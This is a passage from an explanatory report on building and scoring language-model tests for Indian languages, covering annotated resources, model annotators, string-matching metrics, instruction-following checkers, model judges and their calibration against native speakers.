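*A Pāṇinian Foundation for Indic Language Processing* (Banerjee and Varshney, 2026) counts 24 treebanks in 18 South Asian languages in the May 2026 release of Universal Dependencies (UD). UD as a whole grew from 296 treebanks in November 2024 to 339 a year later, according to *Download UD treebanks*, so running the MultiBLiMP software again would probably add languages.

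The next table lists some of the main resources, many of which come from the survey by Kumar and colleagues. A morphological analyser is software that breaks a word into its parts and labels their grammatical features.

| Language | Data and tools |
|---|---|
| Hindi | UD treebank of 16,647 sentences; taggers |
| Urdu | treebank of 7,854 sentences outside UD; UD treebank |
| Marathi | UD treebank of about 466 sentences; 32,354 other sentences with part-of-speech tags; tagger |
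| Sanskrit | UD treebanks; word splitters, taggers and parsers |
| Tamil, Telugu | UD treebanks; morphological analysers |
| Gujarati, Malayalam | morphological analysers |
| Bengali | tagged news text |
| Nepali | 8,000 words with their lemmas; lemmatizer |
| Odia, Assamese | taggers |
| Bhojpuri | UD treebank; tagged sentences |
| Magahi | tagged sentences; comparison of taggers |
| Angika | tagged sentences |

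Bhojpuri, Magahi and Angika are related languages of Bihar and neighbouring areas. Researchers can use tagged sentences in these languages to measure how well a Hindi tagger works on them, but the sentences don't provide the verb forms needed to make minimal pairs.

Kumar and colleagues name no tagger or lemmatizer for Bodo, Dogri or Konkani in the main text of their survey, and for Santali they mention only work on tokenizers. They may have missed some tools, but a tool doesn't help test makers who can't find it or can't get permission to use it.

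For *L3Cube-MahaPOS* (Ingle, Ghode and colleagues, 2026), Marathi speakers tagged 32,354 sentences from news sites by hand, about 70 times as many as the UD treebank has. MultiBLiMP could not make any pairs from them, because the tags identify a word as a noun or verb but don't give its gender, number, lemma or relation to other words.

The best Marathi tagger trained on this data labels 88.7% of words and punctuation marks correctly, compared with over 97% for good English taggers. The test sentences average 14.2 words and punctuation marks, so if errors fall at random, the Marathi tagger would label only about 18% of sentences without a mistake (0.887^14.2), compared with about 65% for an English tagger with 97% accuracy. Nonsense sentences built from the Marathi tagger's output would therefore contain many errors that using a hand-checked treebank would avoid.

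Lemmatizing is also harder in many Indian languages because sounds change where the parts of a word meet. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) gives the Kannada example *mane* ("house") plus *inda* ("from"), which becomes *maneyinda*. Cutting off *inda* leaves *maney*, which isn't a word. A lemmatizer has to remove the *y* as well, but only where the joining rule added it.

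Older Nepali lemmatizers relied on rules and stored word lists, and often failed on misspelled or unfamiliar words. *Nepali Lemmatization with Multilingual Transformers* (Regmi, Dawadi and Bal, 2026) instead trained language models to produce the lemma directly from the inflected word. The best model was right 96.1% of the time, but did less well on complex forms.

The researchers also tested whether lemmas help with other tasks. With lemmas, a standard measure of how often the top result of a document search is relevant rose from 0.71 to 0.90. A search for "house" can then find a text that contains only the inflected form meaning "in the house". The same mismatch between word forms arises when software compares a model's written answer with an answer key.

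Even where annotated text exists, it often doesn't follow the UD scheme. Banerjee and Varshney describe a common set of part-of-speech tags for Indian languages, and a Hindi and Urdu treebank based on the grammatical roles defined by the ancient Sanskrit grammarian Pāṇini. Neither matches UD, and conversion often loses information. MultiBLiMP can search 101 languages with one set of rules only because every UD treebank uses the same labels.

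Banerjee and Varshney want a shared annotation scheme based on Pāṇini's grammar, which they argue fits languages from different families better than Universal Dependencies (UD) does. A shared scheme would make it easier to reuse tools across Indian languages. But the tests they propose don't exist yet, and a separate Indian scheme would make comparisons with other languages harder. The new labels could be added to UD labels instead of replacing them.

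### Language models as annotators

If a language model could annotate text reliably, annotating a language would no longer take specialists years. Vidal-Gorène, Kindt and Cafiero (2026) tested this in *Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages*, using historical Greek, Armenian, Georgian and Syriac. They gave several models a list of about 60 permitted tags and up to 500 annotated words as examples. For comparison, they trained PIE, a small neural network designed for this work, on up to 5,000 words.

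The table shows accuracy in percent on about 300 words per language, taken from different works than the examples.

| Language | Tags: GPT-4o, no examples | Tags: GPT-4o, 500 words | Tags: PIE, 5,000 words | Lemmas: GPT-4o, no examples | Lemmas: GPT-4o, 500 words | Lemmas: PIE, 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 81.1 | 93.7 | 47.6 | 89.1 | 94.2 | 45.3 |
| Armenian | 78.1 | 87.1 | 46.1 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 59.8 |
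| Georgian | 75.4 | 84.2 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 74.2 | 48.5 |
| Syriac | 39.6 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 25.4 | 64.1 | 25.0 |

With 500 examples, GPT-4o beat PIE everywhere, although PIE had ten times as much annotated text. But PIE does far better when trained on larger collections, and in earlier work on the same kinds of Armenian, Georgian and Syriac text it reached over 91% for lemmas and 92% for tags. The language model's advantage is greatest when there is almost nothing to train on.

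GPT-4o did best in Greek, which has a large scholarly literature, and worst in Syriac, where nearly half of the test words combine several units, such as a preposition and a noun. This ranking suggests that models may also do poorly in Santali or Bodo. However, some of the Syriac errors were only formatting mistakes, so the score may understate the model's ability. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and current models may do much better.

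The reference labels began as the output of rule-based software and neural networks, so the scores may partly measure agreement with older software. Vidal-Gorène and colleagues recommend language models as an aid for starting an annotation project, a more cautious conclusion than saying the models can replace annotators.

Using a model's labels to test models is circular. Suppose a model misunderstands a rule of Santali grammar, and software uses its labels to build a test whose answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions. A model that shares the misunderstanding can score 100%, while a model with perfect Santali scores 90%. The high score would also make the labels look reliable. Using a different company's model as the annotator helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and models trained on similar web text may well make the same ones.

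Automatic annotators also depend on the treebanks they are supposed to replace. *Extending omnes flores for the EvaLatin 2026 Dependency Parsing Tasks* (Matsuda and Asahara, 2026) describes a sentence parser built on a language model, whose default version was trained on 40 UD treebanks. A language with no treebank can benefit from such a parser only if its grammar resembles that of the training languages.

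A safer approach is for a model to draft the labels and for native speakers to correct them. Speakers should also annotate some sentences without seeing the draft, since they may leave a wrong label alone if it looks plausible. Comparing these annotations with the corrected draft would show how many errors remain. If speakers annotated 500 words and 5% of the draft's labels were wrong, the standard error of the estimated error rate would be about one percentage point.

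### The case against these tools

One view is that researchers should test the whole task, from question to answer, and spend their money on speakers who can write good questions. Language models learn from raw text, and users don't have to lemmatize their questions. They care about whether the model answers them, not whether it can rank two test sentences. Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge that treebanks and word-form lists have become more marginal since large language models arrived.

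Much of this argument is right for Hindi. Models from 2024 and 2025 already get 99% of the Hindi pairs in MultiBLiMP right, so we would learn little from another thousand of the same kind. A test of whether a model can explain a medical leaflet in Hindi would be more useful.

But most of the tests discussed so far don't require the model to write in the language. MMLU answers are letters and MGSM answers are numbers. A model could do well on both in Marathi and still use the wrong gender in half its sentences. Tests with longer answers can catch such errors, but only if the person or model grading them notices bad grammar and counts it. A low grade may also not show whether the grammar, the facts or the reasoning was at fault.

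There is some evidence that grammar and usefulness can diverge. Jumelet and colleagues found that the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, which is meant to make it more useful, lowers accuracy on minimal pairs by about 3.3 percentage points on average. The test method may explain part of this drop, because chatbots are trained to answer requests, while MultiBLiMP measures the probability of isolated sentences. Asking the model which sentence is correct may suit large chatbots better, and it is often the only option for commercial models that don't reveal these probabilities.

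Minimal pairs test only whether a model can pick the grammatical sentence from two. A model that picks correctly may still make the same error in its own writing. Software can check that writing by parsing each sentence and looking for verbs that break the agreement rules, but this requires a good parser for the language. Such a check would be valuable in Marathi, but the existing tools are probably too weak for it.

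For languages without treebanks, a small test approved by native speakers may take the least work to build. *TatBLiMP* (2026) has 1,248 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for Tatar, a language with about five million speakers and few digital resources. It takes its 16 grammatical topics from a test for Turkish, a related language. Models trained specifically on Tatar did better on it than much larger general models. A team working on Bhojpuri or Dogri could adapt the Hindi and Urdu tests, with speakers checking every pair because a rule that holds in Hindi may not hold in those languages.

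## How written answers are scored: word matching, overlap measures and judges

Software can mark a multiple-choice answer in any language because the answer is a single letter. Written answers are harder to mark because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and in a heavily inflected language the words themselves can take many forms. Researchers compare written answers with a reference answer, check them against fixed rules, or have a language model grade them. Any of these methods can work differently for Hindi than for English, which would change the measured gap between the two languages.

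### Comparing an answer with a reference

Under exact match, an answer gets a point only if it is identical to the reference, usually after software has removed punctuation and extra spaces. This suits numbers and names but is strict for anything longer. The *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Benchmarks, Harmonization, Annotation, and Standardization* (2025) describe a contest in which software had to group the words of Hindi sentences, and the best entry scored 45.13% on exact match. A low exact-match score doesn't mean most of the output is wrong. A system that makes six decisions per sentence and gets each one right 87.5% of the time would get all six right in only about 45% of sentences.

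Word-level F1 gives partial credit. Precision, *P*, is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall, *R*, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, also counts shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. ROUGE software often includes an English stemmer, which shortens "walked" and "walking" to "walk" but doesn't do the same for Hindi verbs. By default, one widely used Python package also deletes every character except the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9, so it scores a Hindi answer only on those digits and any words in Latin letters.

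BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures precision for sequences of one, two, three and four words and lowers the score of translations that are too short:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^(1/4),

where *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the four precisions and BP is the penalty for shortness. A ten-word sentence has seven four-word sequences, and one changed ending in the middle spoils four of them. If no four-word sequence matches, the whole score is zero unless the software adjusts for this, so BLEU is of little use for short answers.

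chrF compares characters instead of words. It takes sequences of one to six characters, ignores spaces, averages the precision and recall over the six lengths, and gives recall more weight:

chrF = 100 × 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*).

Suppose a Hindi question asks who wrote a letter, and the reference answer is छोटा बेटा (*choṭā beṭā*), "the younger son". The word for "who" in this question carries the marker *ne*, so a Hindi speaker would naturally reply छोटे बेटे ने (*choṭe beṭe ne*). The marker changes the endings of the other two words. The table compares this reply with a wrong one.

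| Answer | Meaning | Correct? | Exact match | Word F1 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *choṭā beṭā* | the younger son | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 100 |
| *choṭe beṭe ne* | the younger son, as the doer | yes | 0 | 0.00 | 26 |
| *choṭā bhāī* | the younger brother | no | 0 | 0.50 | 27 |

Word F1 scores the wrong answer well above the correct one. chrF gives some credit for the shared stems but still scores the two replies about the same. If a lemmatizer turns the correct reply into *choṭā beṭā ne*, its F1 rises to 0.80 and it scores above the wrong one, but many Indian languages have no good lemmatizer.

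This example is deliberately awkward. Over thousands of long sentences, such distortions partly cancel out, so a character measure can still be useful for comparing two translation systems in the same language. It is much less reliable for short answers to factual questions.

### Three measures, one set of answers

Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways in *L3Cube-IndicQuest*. The dataset has 200 questions about literature, history, geography, politics and economics, each in English and 19 Indian languages. It is smaller than L3Cube-IndicQuest v2, the 2026 test described earlier. The researchers wrote the questions in English and translated them with Google Translate. They calculated F1 and ROUGE-L, and also had the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B grade the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the reference answers. The table shows some of the results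 for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model.

| Language | F1 | ROUGE-L | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.21 | 4.17 |
| Hindi | 0.57 | 0.10 | 4.11 |
| Punjabi | 0.47 | 0.10 | 3.79 |
| Assamese | 0.35 | 0.01 | 3.78 |
| Sanskrit | 0.23 | 0.01 | 4.06 |
| Bengali | 0.03 | 0.06 | 3.28 |

Gemma's Punjabi answers score twice as high as its Sanskrit answers on F1, but Llama, the judge, rates the Sanskrit answers higher. Sanskrit is heavily inflected and often joins neighbouring words, so F1 may be too low for the Sanskrit answers. Llama may also score them too generously. Rohera and colleagues had no human ratings, so their results can't show which measure is more accurate.

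The low Bengali F1 scores are almost certainly due to a processing error. All four models that answered in Bengali, including the 405B Llama, score 0.02 or 0.03, while scores for Assamese, which uses nearly the same script, range from 0.23 to 0.35.

The ROUGE-L scores also look suspicious. Gemma gets about 0.10 in Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Gujarati but 0.04 or less in Marathi, Nepali and Assamese, where writers more often use the digits of their own script. The software may have discarded everything except Latin letters and the digits 0 to 9, which would produce roughly this pattern. This is only a guess, because Bengali fits the pattern less well and the paper doesn't name the ROUGE software.

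All three models that Llama judged in Odia and Urdu have the same average score in both languages (1.66, 2.70 and 2.79), although their F1 scores in the two languages differ widely. One set of averages is probably a copy of the other.

The choice of measure can determine whether a gap appears. GPT-4o scores higher in Hindi than in English on F1 (0.73 against 0.70) and slightly higher with the judge (4.49 against 4.45), but lower on ROUGE-L (0.13 against 0.23). Rohera and colleagues conclude that all the models are significantly stronger in English, but this doesn't hold for GPT-4o in Hindi on two of their three measures.

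*BHRAM-IL*, a test of hallucinations (invented or false statements) in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English, also reports two scores for the same answers. Across 14 models and 10,265 questions, the main score is 0.23 out of 1, and a more forgiving "language-corrected fuzzy" score is 0.385, two-thirds higher.

### Instructions that software can check

Another approach is to ask the model for something that software can check without a reference answer, such as a response with exactly two bullet points. IFEval, an English test, has 541 such prompts covering 25 types of instruction. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) extends it to 14 Indian languages, with about 800 prompts per language, split into two halves.

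For the translated half, the team first replaced American references with Indian ones. An essay by the US president became one by India's prime minister, and a question about sights in Bohemia became one about Chennai. The team added "Respond in English" to prompts about capital letters, which Indian scripts lack. It dropped the prompts it couldn't repair, which left 490.

The checker searches for the required word given in the prompt, but software that translates the keyword and the whole prompt separately may choose two different words. The team therefore translated each keyword first, put it into the English prompt, and then translated the prompt around it. Sometimes two English keywords had the same translation, as with "mom" and "mother", which both became माँ. A script caught such cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested alternatives.

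The native half starts from text in Indian languages. The team picked about 30 characteristic words per language from a large text collection, then looked for passages that already satisfied a rule, such as containing one of these words exactly twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a prompt that could plausibly have led to each passage. Each prompt therefore has at least one natural text that obeys its rule, which isn't certain for a translated prompt. The native half covers only six kinds of rule: including a word, avoiding one, using one a set number of times, starting with one, and writing a set number of sentences or paragraphs.

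One native speaker per language then accepted or rejected each prompt. The reviewers accepted 97% of the translated prompts and 84% of the native ones, but only 59% of the native ones in Assamese. They also corrected 61 of 200 keywords in Sanskrit and 58 in Nepali, compared with five each in Malayalam and Urdu. Because each language had only one reviewer, nobody can tell how much of the variation between languages comes from the prompts and how much from the reviewers.

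The original IFEval software counts words and sentences with NLTK, a toolkit built mainly around English. Jayakumar and colleagues used the Indic NLP Library, which handles the sentence marks and word breaks of Indian scripts. The choice of library affects any rule about length. Hindi sentences end in a danda (।), so a program that splits text only at full stops would count a ten-sentence answer as one sentence.

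NVIDIA's *IFEval-Hi Evaluation Framework*, the documentation for a separate Hindi version, lists further repairs. The company added Hindi forms of "yes", "no" and "maybe" to the permitted answers and removed a check that allowed only English letters. It also raised the maximum length of a reply from 1,280 to 4,096 tokens. One of IndicIFEval's Bengali prompts asks for at least 600 words. If each word takes three tokens, the answer needs at least 1,800 tokens, so a model could not follow the instruction under the old limit.

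NVIDIA also merges variant spellings before scoring, for example by treating क़ and क as the same letter and deleting the nasal sign ँ. Many Hindi writers leave out the dot in क़, so merging the two letters prevents correct answers from being marked wrong over spelling. It occasionally merges two different words, such as *qamar* ("moon") and *kamar* ("waist"), but this will rarely raise a model's score.

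### The two halves disagree

A model passes a prompt only if its answer follows every instruction in it. A model that follows each instruction 95% of the time passes about 86% of prompts with three instructions. To compare languages, Jayakumar and colleagues used the 321 translated prompts that the reviewers had accepted in all 14 languages. The native prompts differ between languages and have no English version. The table shows the percentage of prompts passed.

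| Model | English, translated half | Hindi, translated half | Indian average, translated half | Hindi, native half | Indian average, native half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 58.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 77.9 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9 | 88.8 | 79.8 | 75.5 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 85.0 | 76.1 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 53.6 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
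| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.2 | 27.1 | 18.3 | 60.8 | 52.7 |

On the translated half, GPT-5 scores 6.1 points lower in the Indian languages than in English, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 5.3 points lower. In Hindi, GPT-5's gap is only 2.2 points, or seven prompts out of 321. Its lowest score is 80.4%, in Sanskrit. The weaker models have much larger gaps, and Llama 3.1 8B passes fewer than half as many prompts in the Indian languages as in English. When Qwen3 models generated reasoning before answering, their scores rose by about five to eight points, and the gap with English narrowed for nearly all model sizes.

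On the native half, GPT-5 ranks first, 13 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. With more than 5,000 prompts, a gap that large could not be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on the translated half, but with a small lead that could be.

The lower rows of the table make it doubtful that GPT-5 is better at following instructions with native Indian content. The native Hindi prompts do not mainly measure command of Hindi, since Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest and weakest models in the study, passes 60.8% of them, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro. On the translated Hindi prompts, Llama passes 27.1% and Gemini passes 91.0%.

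Part of the explanation may be that the software checks only whether an answer follows the rule. A rambling or nonsensical answer passes if it doesn't contain a forbidden word. A strong model may write a longer essay with a title and headings, which gives it more chances to use a keyword a third time or exceed the paragraph limit. Jayakumar and colleagues don't break down the native scores by type of rule, so readers can't check this explanation.

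One of the sample prompts has a rule that conflicts with its task. It asks for a Kannada dialogue in which an official stresses to a citizen that people may no longer use the word "building" in official communication, but it also forbids that word anywhere in the answer. A model that writes the official's main line in the obvious way therefore fails, while one that leaves the line out can pass.

### Missing keywords and missing word forms

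Models were good at avoiding forbidden words and much worse at including required ones, especially when a word had to appear a set number of times. Jayakumar and colleagues take this to mean that models can suppress a concept but struggle to produce an exact word form. A simpler explanation for the success with forbidden words is that any given word is absent from most texts, so an answer usually passes the check by default.

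The checker may cause some of the failures to include a required word. If a Hindi prompt requires लड़का (*laṛkā*, "boy") and the model writes only लड़के ने (*laṛke ne*), a search for the exact characters finds no match. The same kind of search is more likely to succeed in English, because "boys" contains "boy".

Whether a plain search finds an inflected noun depends on the noun. The Hindi plural किताबें contains the singular किताब (*kitāb*, "book"), so a search for the singular succeeds. Marathi घरात ("in the house") also contains घर ("house"). A plain search misses nouns whose last vowel changes, like *laṛkā*.

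Inflected forms complicate tests that require a word an exact number of times. One native prompt requires the Assamese word নাগৰিকত্ব ("citizenship") exactly twice. If the model writes it twice in that form and once as নাগৰিকত্বৰ ("of citizenship"), a search for the characters finds three matches, so the answer fails. It would pass under a search for whole words, which finds only two. An Odia prompt requires ରହିଲା ("remained") exactly twice. That form is singular, so a model would need a different one to write about several people or to show respect to one person.

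Strict matching is defensible because a user who asks for a particular word may want that exact form, and a capable model can nearly always include one sentence where the boy is the subject and needs no marker. But the same rule lowers a model's score more in Hindi than in English, so some of the measured gap between the two languages would come from the rule.

Jayakumar and colleagues don't explain how their checker treats inflected forms. GPT-5 fails 7.2% of the translated Hindi prompts, so checker errors can account for at most 7.2 percentage points, and most of these failures may be real. It fails 19.6% of the prompts in Sanskrit, which has the richest inflection of the 14 languages. A strict checker would lower Sanskrit scores the most, but GPT-5 being weak in Sanskrit would produce the same result.

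A native speaker could settle much of this by reading 100 answers that failed for lack of a keyword. If 30 of them contained the word in another form, about 30% of such failures would be checker errors, with a standard error of 4.6 points. Jayakumar and colleagues' "keyword" category is too broad for this check because it also includes rules about titles, commas and quotation marks.

Whole-word searches can also go wrong in Indian scripts. Many programs find the edges of a word with a Python rule that looks for a switch between letters and other characters. A user, RegEx4All (2009), told Python's developers that a search for the Gujarati word રત with this rule also matches રતા, which has an extra vowel sign at the end. Barnett (2013) showed the cause in *\w not helpful for non-Roman scripts*, where Python's standard search tool returned only ह as the first word in हिन्दी ("Hindi") because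 it didn't count the vowel sign that follows as part of a word. A separate tool called *regex* returned the whole word.

A forbidden-word check that relies on this rule would go wrong in both directions:

| Forbidden word | Text in the answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| मन (*man*, "mind") | मना (*manā*, "prohibited") | false alarm | Python places the end of a word before the vowel sign |
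| लड़का (*laṛkā*, "boy") | लड़का, followed by a space | missed | neither the vowel sign nor the space counts as a letter, so Python finds no edge |

The second error would make models look better at avoiding forbidden words than they are. The IndicIFEval paper doesn't describe its forbidden-word rule, so it's unclear whether this error affects its scores. Jayakumar and colleagues have released their evaluation set-up, and the two examples in the table would be enough to test it for the error.

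### Model judges

In rubric grading, a model judge receives a list of criteria. IndQA has separate criteria for each question, while Rohera and colleagues used the same five for every question: factual accuracy, relevance, clarity, conciseness and whether the answer is in the language of the question. Llama graded each criterion from 1 to 5, then gave an overall grade in which accuracy counted most.

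In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so a careful researcher runs each pair twice with the order swapped and counts a changed verdict as a tie. The results of many comparisons yield a strength for each model, such that

P(A beats B) = *a*/(*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models. If A wins 75% of its comparisons with B, it is three times as strong on this scale.

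Picking the better of two answers is often easier than grading one, but these pairwise comparisons can't measure the gap in quality between English and Hindi answers. One of two Hindi answers wins even if both are bad, so a model can lead the Hindi rankings while giving Hindi speakers much worse answers than English speakers get.

*PARIKSHA* (2024) compared human and model ratings in several Indian languages. Its Hindi results cover 14 models. Each answer could earn two points for acceptable language, two for how well it did the task, and one for containing no hallucinations. The table shows average ratings for five of the models and for all 14.

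| Model | Total, people | Total, judge | Language, people | Language, judge | No hallucinations, people | No hallucinations, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.95 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AryaBhatta-GemmaGenZ | 4.20 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Aya-23 35B | 4.15 | 5.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 4.10 | 4.95 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Navarasa | 3.80 | 4.40 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
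| Average of all 14 | 4.26 | 4.71 | 1.92 | 1.88 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

The judge gave 13 of the 14 models a higher total than people did. It gave five models a perfect 5.00, while people's totals for those models ranged from 4.15 to 4.95. Aya-23 35B tied for first in the judge's ranking, but in people's ranking it tied with one other model for ninth.

Hallucinations account for about two-thirds of the difference between people's average total and the judge's. People found them in roughly a third of the answers and the judge in about 3%. For Navarasa, people found them in 60% of answers and the judge in none. A judge fluent in Hindi may still miss a false statement about India if it lacks the relevant knowledge.

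The judge gave slightly lower scores for language than people did. Most of the difference comes from five models that developers had adapted to Indian languages, including Navarasa and AryaBhatta-GemmaGenZ. People gave these models' Hindi an average of 1.98 out of 2, while the judge gave it 1.67. So the judge's scores were too high for facts and, if the human raters were right, too low for these models' Hindi. Subtracting half a point from every total wouldn't correct both errors.

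The ratings are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests about 20 answers per model. With 20 answers, a hallucination score of 0.60 for one model has a standard error of about 0.11. The average over all 14 models is much more precise.

These judgments are from 2024, and newer models may be far better judges. The model judge in NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's 2026 translation check was still unreliable, but it was judging translations, not spotting false statements, so we can't tell from the two results how much model judges have improved.

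### The case for judges

Despite these errors, judges can compare meanings, which string matching can't. A competent judge would recognize that *choṭe beṭe ne* means the younger son and that *choṭā bhāī* doesn't. It can accept a synonym, a different spelling or a number in Bengali digits without anyone writing a rule for it. For a language with no lemmatizer, a judge may be the only affordable way to mark thousands of written answers.

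Going back to multiple-choice questions has drawbacks too. In *MATA*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested 11 models on 729 Telugu questions, some multiple-choice and some open-ended. On the multiple-choice questions, the models relied partly on superficial clues that open-ended questions don't have, such as the position of an answer and patterns in the wrong options.

Judges and rules have different weaknesses, so it is worth using both, with software for tasks like counting sentences and a judge for deciding whether a Kannada dialogue makes sense. Judges also do better with a reference answer, because they then need to compare two statements instead of knowing the fact. Rohera and colleagues gave theirs a reference for this reason.

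A reference answer can't make up for a model judge's poor grasp of the language. Jayakumar and colleagues chose fixed rules partly because earlier research had found model judges inconsistent, biased and often weaker outside English. Model judges therefore most need checking in the languages with the fewest other tools.

### Calibrating a judge with native speakers

Native speakers check a judge by grading a random sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala included such a check for their open-ended Telugu questions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) notes that none of the large models then available listed Telugu as a supported language, which makes it a good candidate for this check.

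The sample gives two numbers: *s*, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *w*, the share of wrong answers that it also accepts. If the true accuracy is *p*, the judge will report

*q* = *sp* + *w*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *w*)/(*s* − *w*).

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Marathi. The judge accepts 98% of correct answers in both languages, but it accepts 10% of wrong answers in English and 40% in Marathi, where the judge is less capable.

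| | English | Marathi | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points |
| Accuracy reported by the judge | 80.4% | 74.8% | 5.6 points |

Strict string matching tends to exaggerate the gap in scores between English and an inflected language, while a generous judge can make it almost disappear. The judge's scores miss nearly three-quarters of the gap.

The team can use the formula to recover the 60%, but only with values of *s* and *w* measured for Marathi, because the English values would leave the score at about 74%. If native speakers grade 200 Marathi answers and find 80 of them wrong, the estimate of *w* has a standard error of 5.5 points. With the smaller uncertainty in *s* included, the corrected accuracy has a standard error of about four points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of wrong answers, so it helps to oversample answers that are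 likely to be wrong and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Simple agreement between the judge and native speakers can be misleading. In the Hindi ratings from *PARIKSHA*, people found no hallucinations in about 68% of the answers. A judge that approved every answer would agree with them 68% of the time without having read anything. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*),

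where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that approves everything, both are 0.68, so kappa is zero.

Native speakers also make mistakes, and a fluent false statement about the Maratha Empire can fool a Marathi speaker who isn't a historian. Two speakers should grade each answer separately, with the reference answer in view. If they often disagree, the rubric may be too vague to apply, and the judge's disagreement with either of them is weak evidence of how well it understands Marathi.

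The team should also repeat the check whenever it changes the judge or tests a much stronger model, because *s* and *w* depend on the answers as well as the judge. A weak model's mistakes may be obvious to any judge. A strong model makes few mistakes, but they are usually plausible, so *w* can rise even with the same judge.

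## How much of the gap lies in the model

Repairing a test usually narrows the measured gap between English and an Indian language but doesn't always close it. GPT-5 Nano still scored lower in Telugu than in English after the MGSM corrections. To find out how much of the remaining gap is a difference in ability, researchers give a model the same content in two languages and keep everything else the same. If the model does worse in one language, it may have been trained on too little text in that language, its tokenizer may split the words into too many pieces, it may recall a fact only in English, or it may misinterpret the question.

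### The same articles in 18 languages

Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, collected 559 articles from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who publish in more than 1,000 languages. Human translators had produced versions in 17 languages besides English. Five models from different companies each read 150 articles, one language at a time, and answered questions about them. The questions, reference answers and replies were always in English, so the results measure only how well a model reads a language.

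The scores are word-level F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main result covers questions that require inference, combining several paragraphs or working out the author's purpose. Models averaged 0.456 with the English articles and 0.077 less across 16 other languages, a loss of about 17%. A correct reply loses points if it uses different words, so a score of 0.456 doesn't mean that more than half the replies were wrong.

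The seventeenth language, Portuguese, serves as a baseline because it has plenty of text online. Models scored 0.395 with the Portuguese articles, 0.061 below English. In the other languages they scored an average of 0.077 below English, a further loss of 0.016.

| Language | Gap to English | Gap to Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.045 | −0.016 |
| Portuguese | 0.061 | 0 |
| Average of the 16 languages | 0.077 | 0.016 |
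| Fon | 0.104 | 0.043 |
| Aymara | 0.109 | 0.048 |
| Ayacucho Quechua | 0.120 | 0.059 |

Nepali is the only Indian language in the study. It belongs to the Scraping-Bys, the class with the second-least data. The five Scraping-By languages in the study have an average gap of 0.085. Aymara and Guarani have larger gaps than the other three, so Nepali, Malagasy and Samoan must average less than 0.08. Nepali is therefore probably close to the overall average, or less than 0.02 below Portuguese.

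Surprisingly, about four-fifths of the average gap also appears in Portuguese, which current models handle well. The scoring may explain part of this. The questions and reference answers were generated from the English articles, so a model that reads the English version can reuse its wording. A model that reads the Portuguese version has to translate, and may pick a synonym that earns no credit. Two of da Silva and Eicher's results fit this explanation. The gap was much larger for answers stated outright in the article (0.242) than for questions about its purpose (0.044), and even replies that a model judge considered correct tended to score lower than their English counterparts.

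If this penalty is about the same in every language, subtracting the Portuguese gap removes it. But the subtraction also removes any real loss of comprehension in Portuguese, so the average ability gap probably lies between 0.016 and 0.077. People who compared pairs of replies without knowing which language the model had read preferred the reply from the language with more data in 85 of 138 decisive cases, which gives some support for a real loss.

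In another check, four of the models answered 36 questions without seeing any article and averaged 0.285. Adding the English article raised the score by 0.147, the Portuguese one by 0.087 and the Fon one by 0.006. A model that can't read Fon at all would therefore keep most of the score it gets with the English article, so the 17% average loss understates how badly comprehension can fail. These figures are rough because the check used so few questions.

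Memorized articles may also make the gap look smaller than it is. The gap was 0.076 for articles published before a model's training data ended and 0.086 for later ones.

### The same database question in Indian languages

*IndicDBBench* (2026) covers more of India's languages and changes the language of the question instead. The model has to write a query in SQL, a standard programming language for databases, that returns the right data. It doesn't have to write in Hindi or Tamil.

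OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 50.8% of 500 tasks correctly in English and an average of 44.3% in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, a gap of 6.5 points. The gap was 6.1 points for GPT-5.4 Mini, 7.0 for Sarvam 105B, which was trained for Indian languages, and 18.6 for Gemma 3 27B. The gaps for the two OpenAI models are probably not due to chance, because each model scored at least 4.4 points lower in each of the five languages than in English. Faulty translations could still account for part of the gap, since a single wrong word can change the data needed to answer a question.

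### Missing words and missing facts

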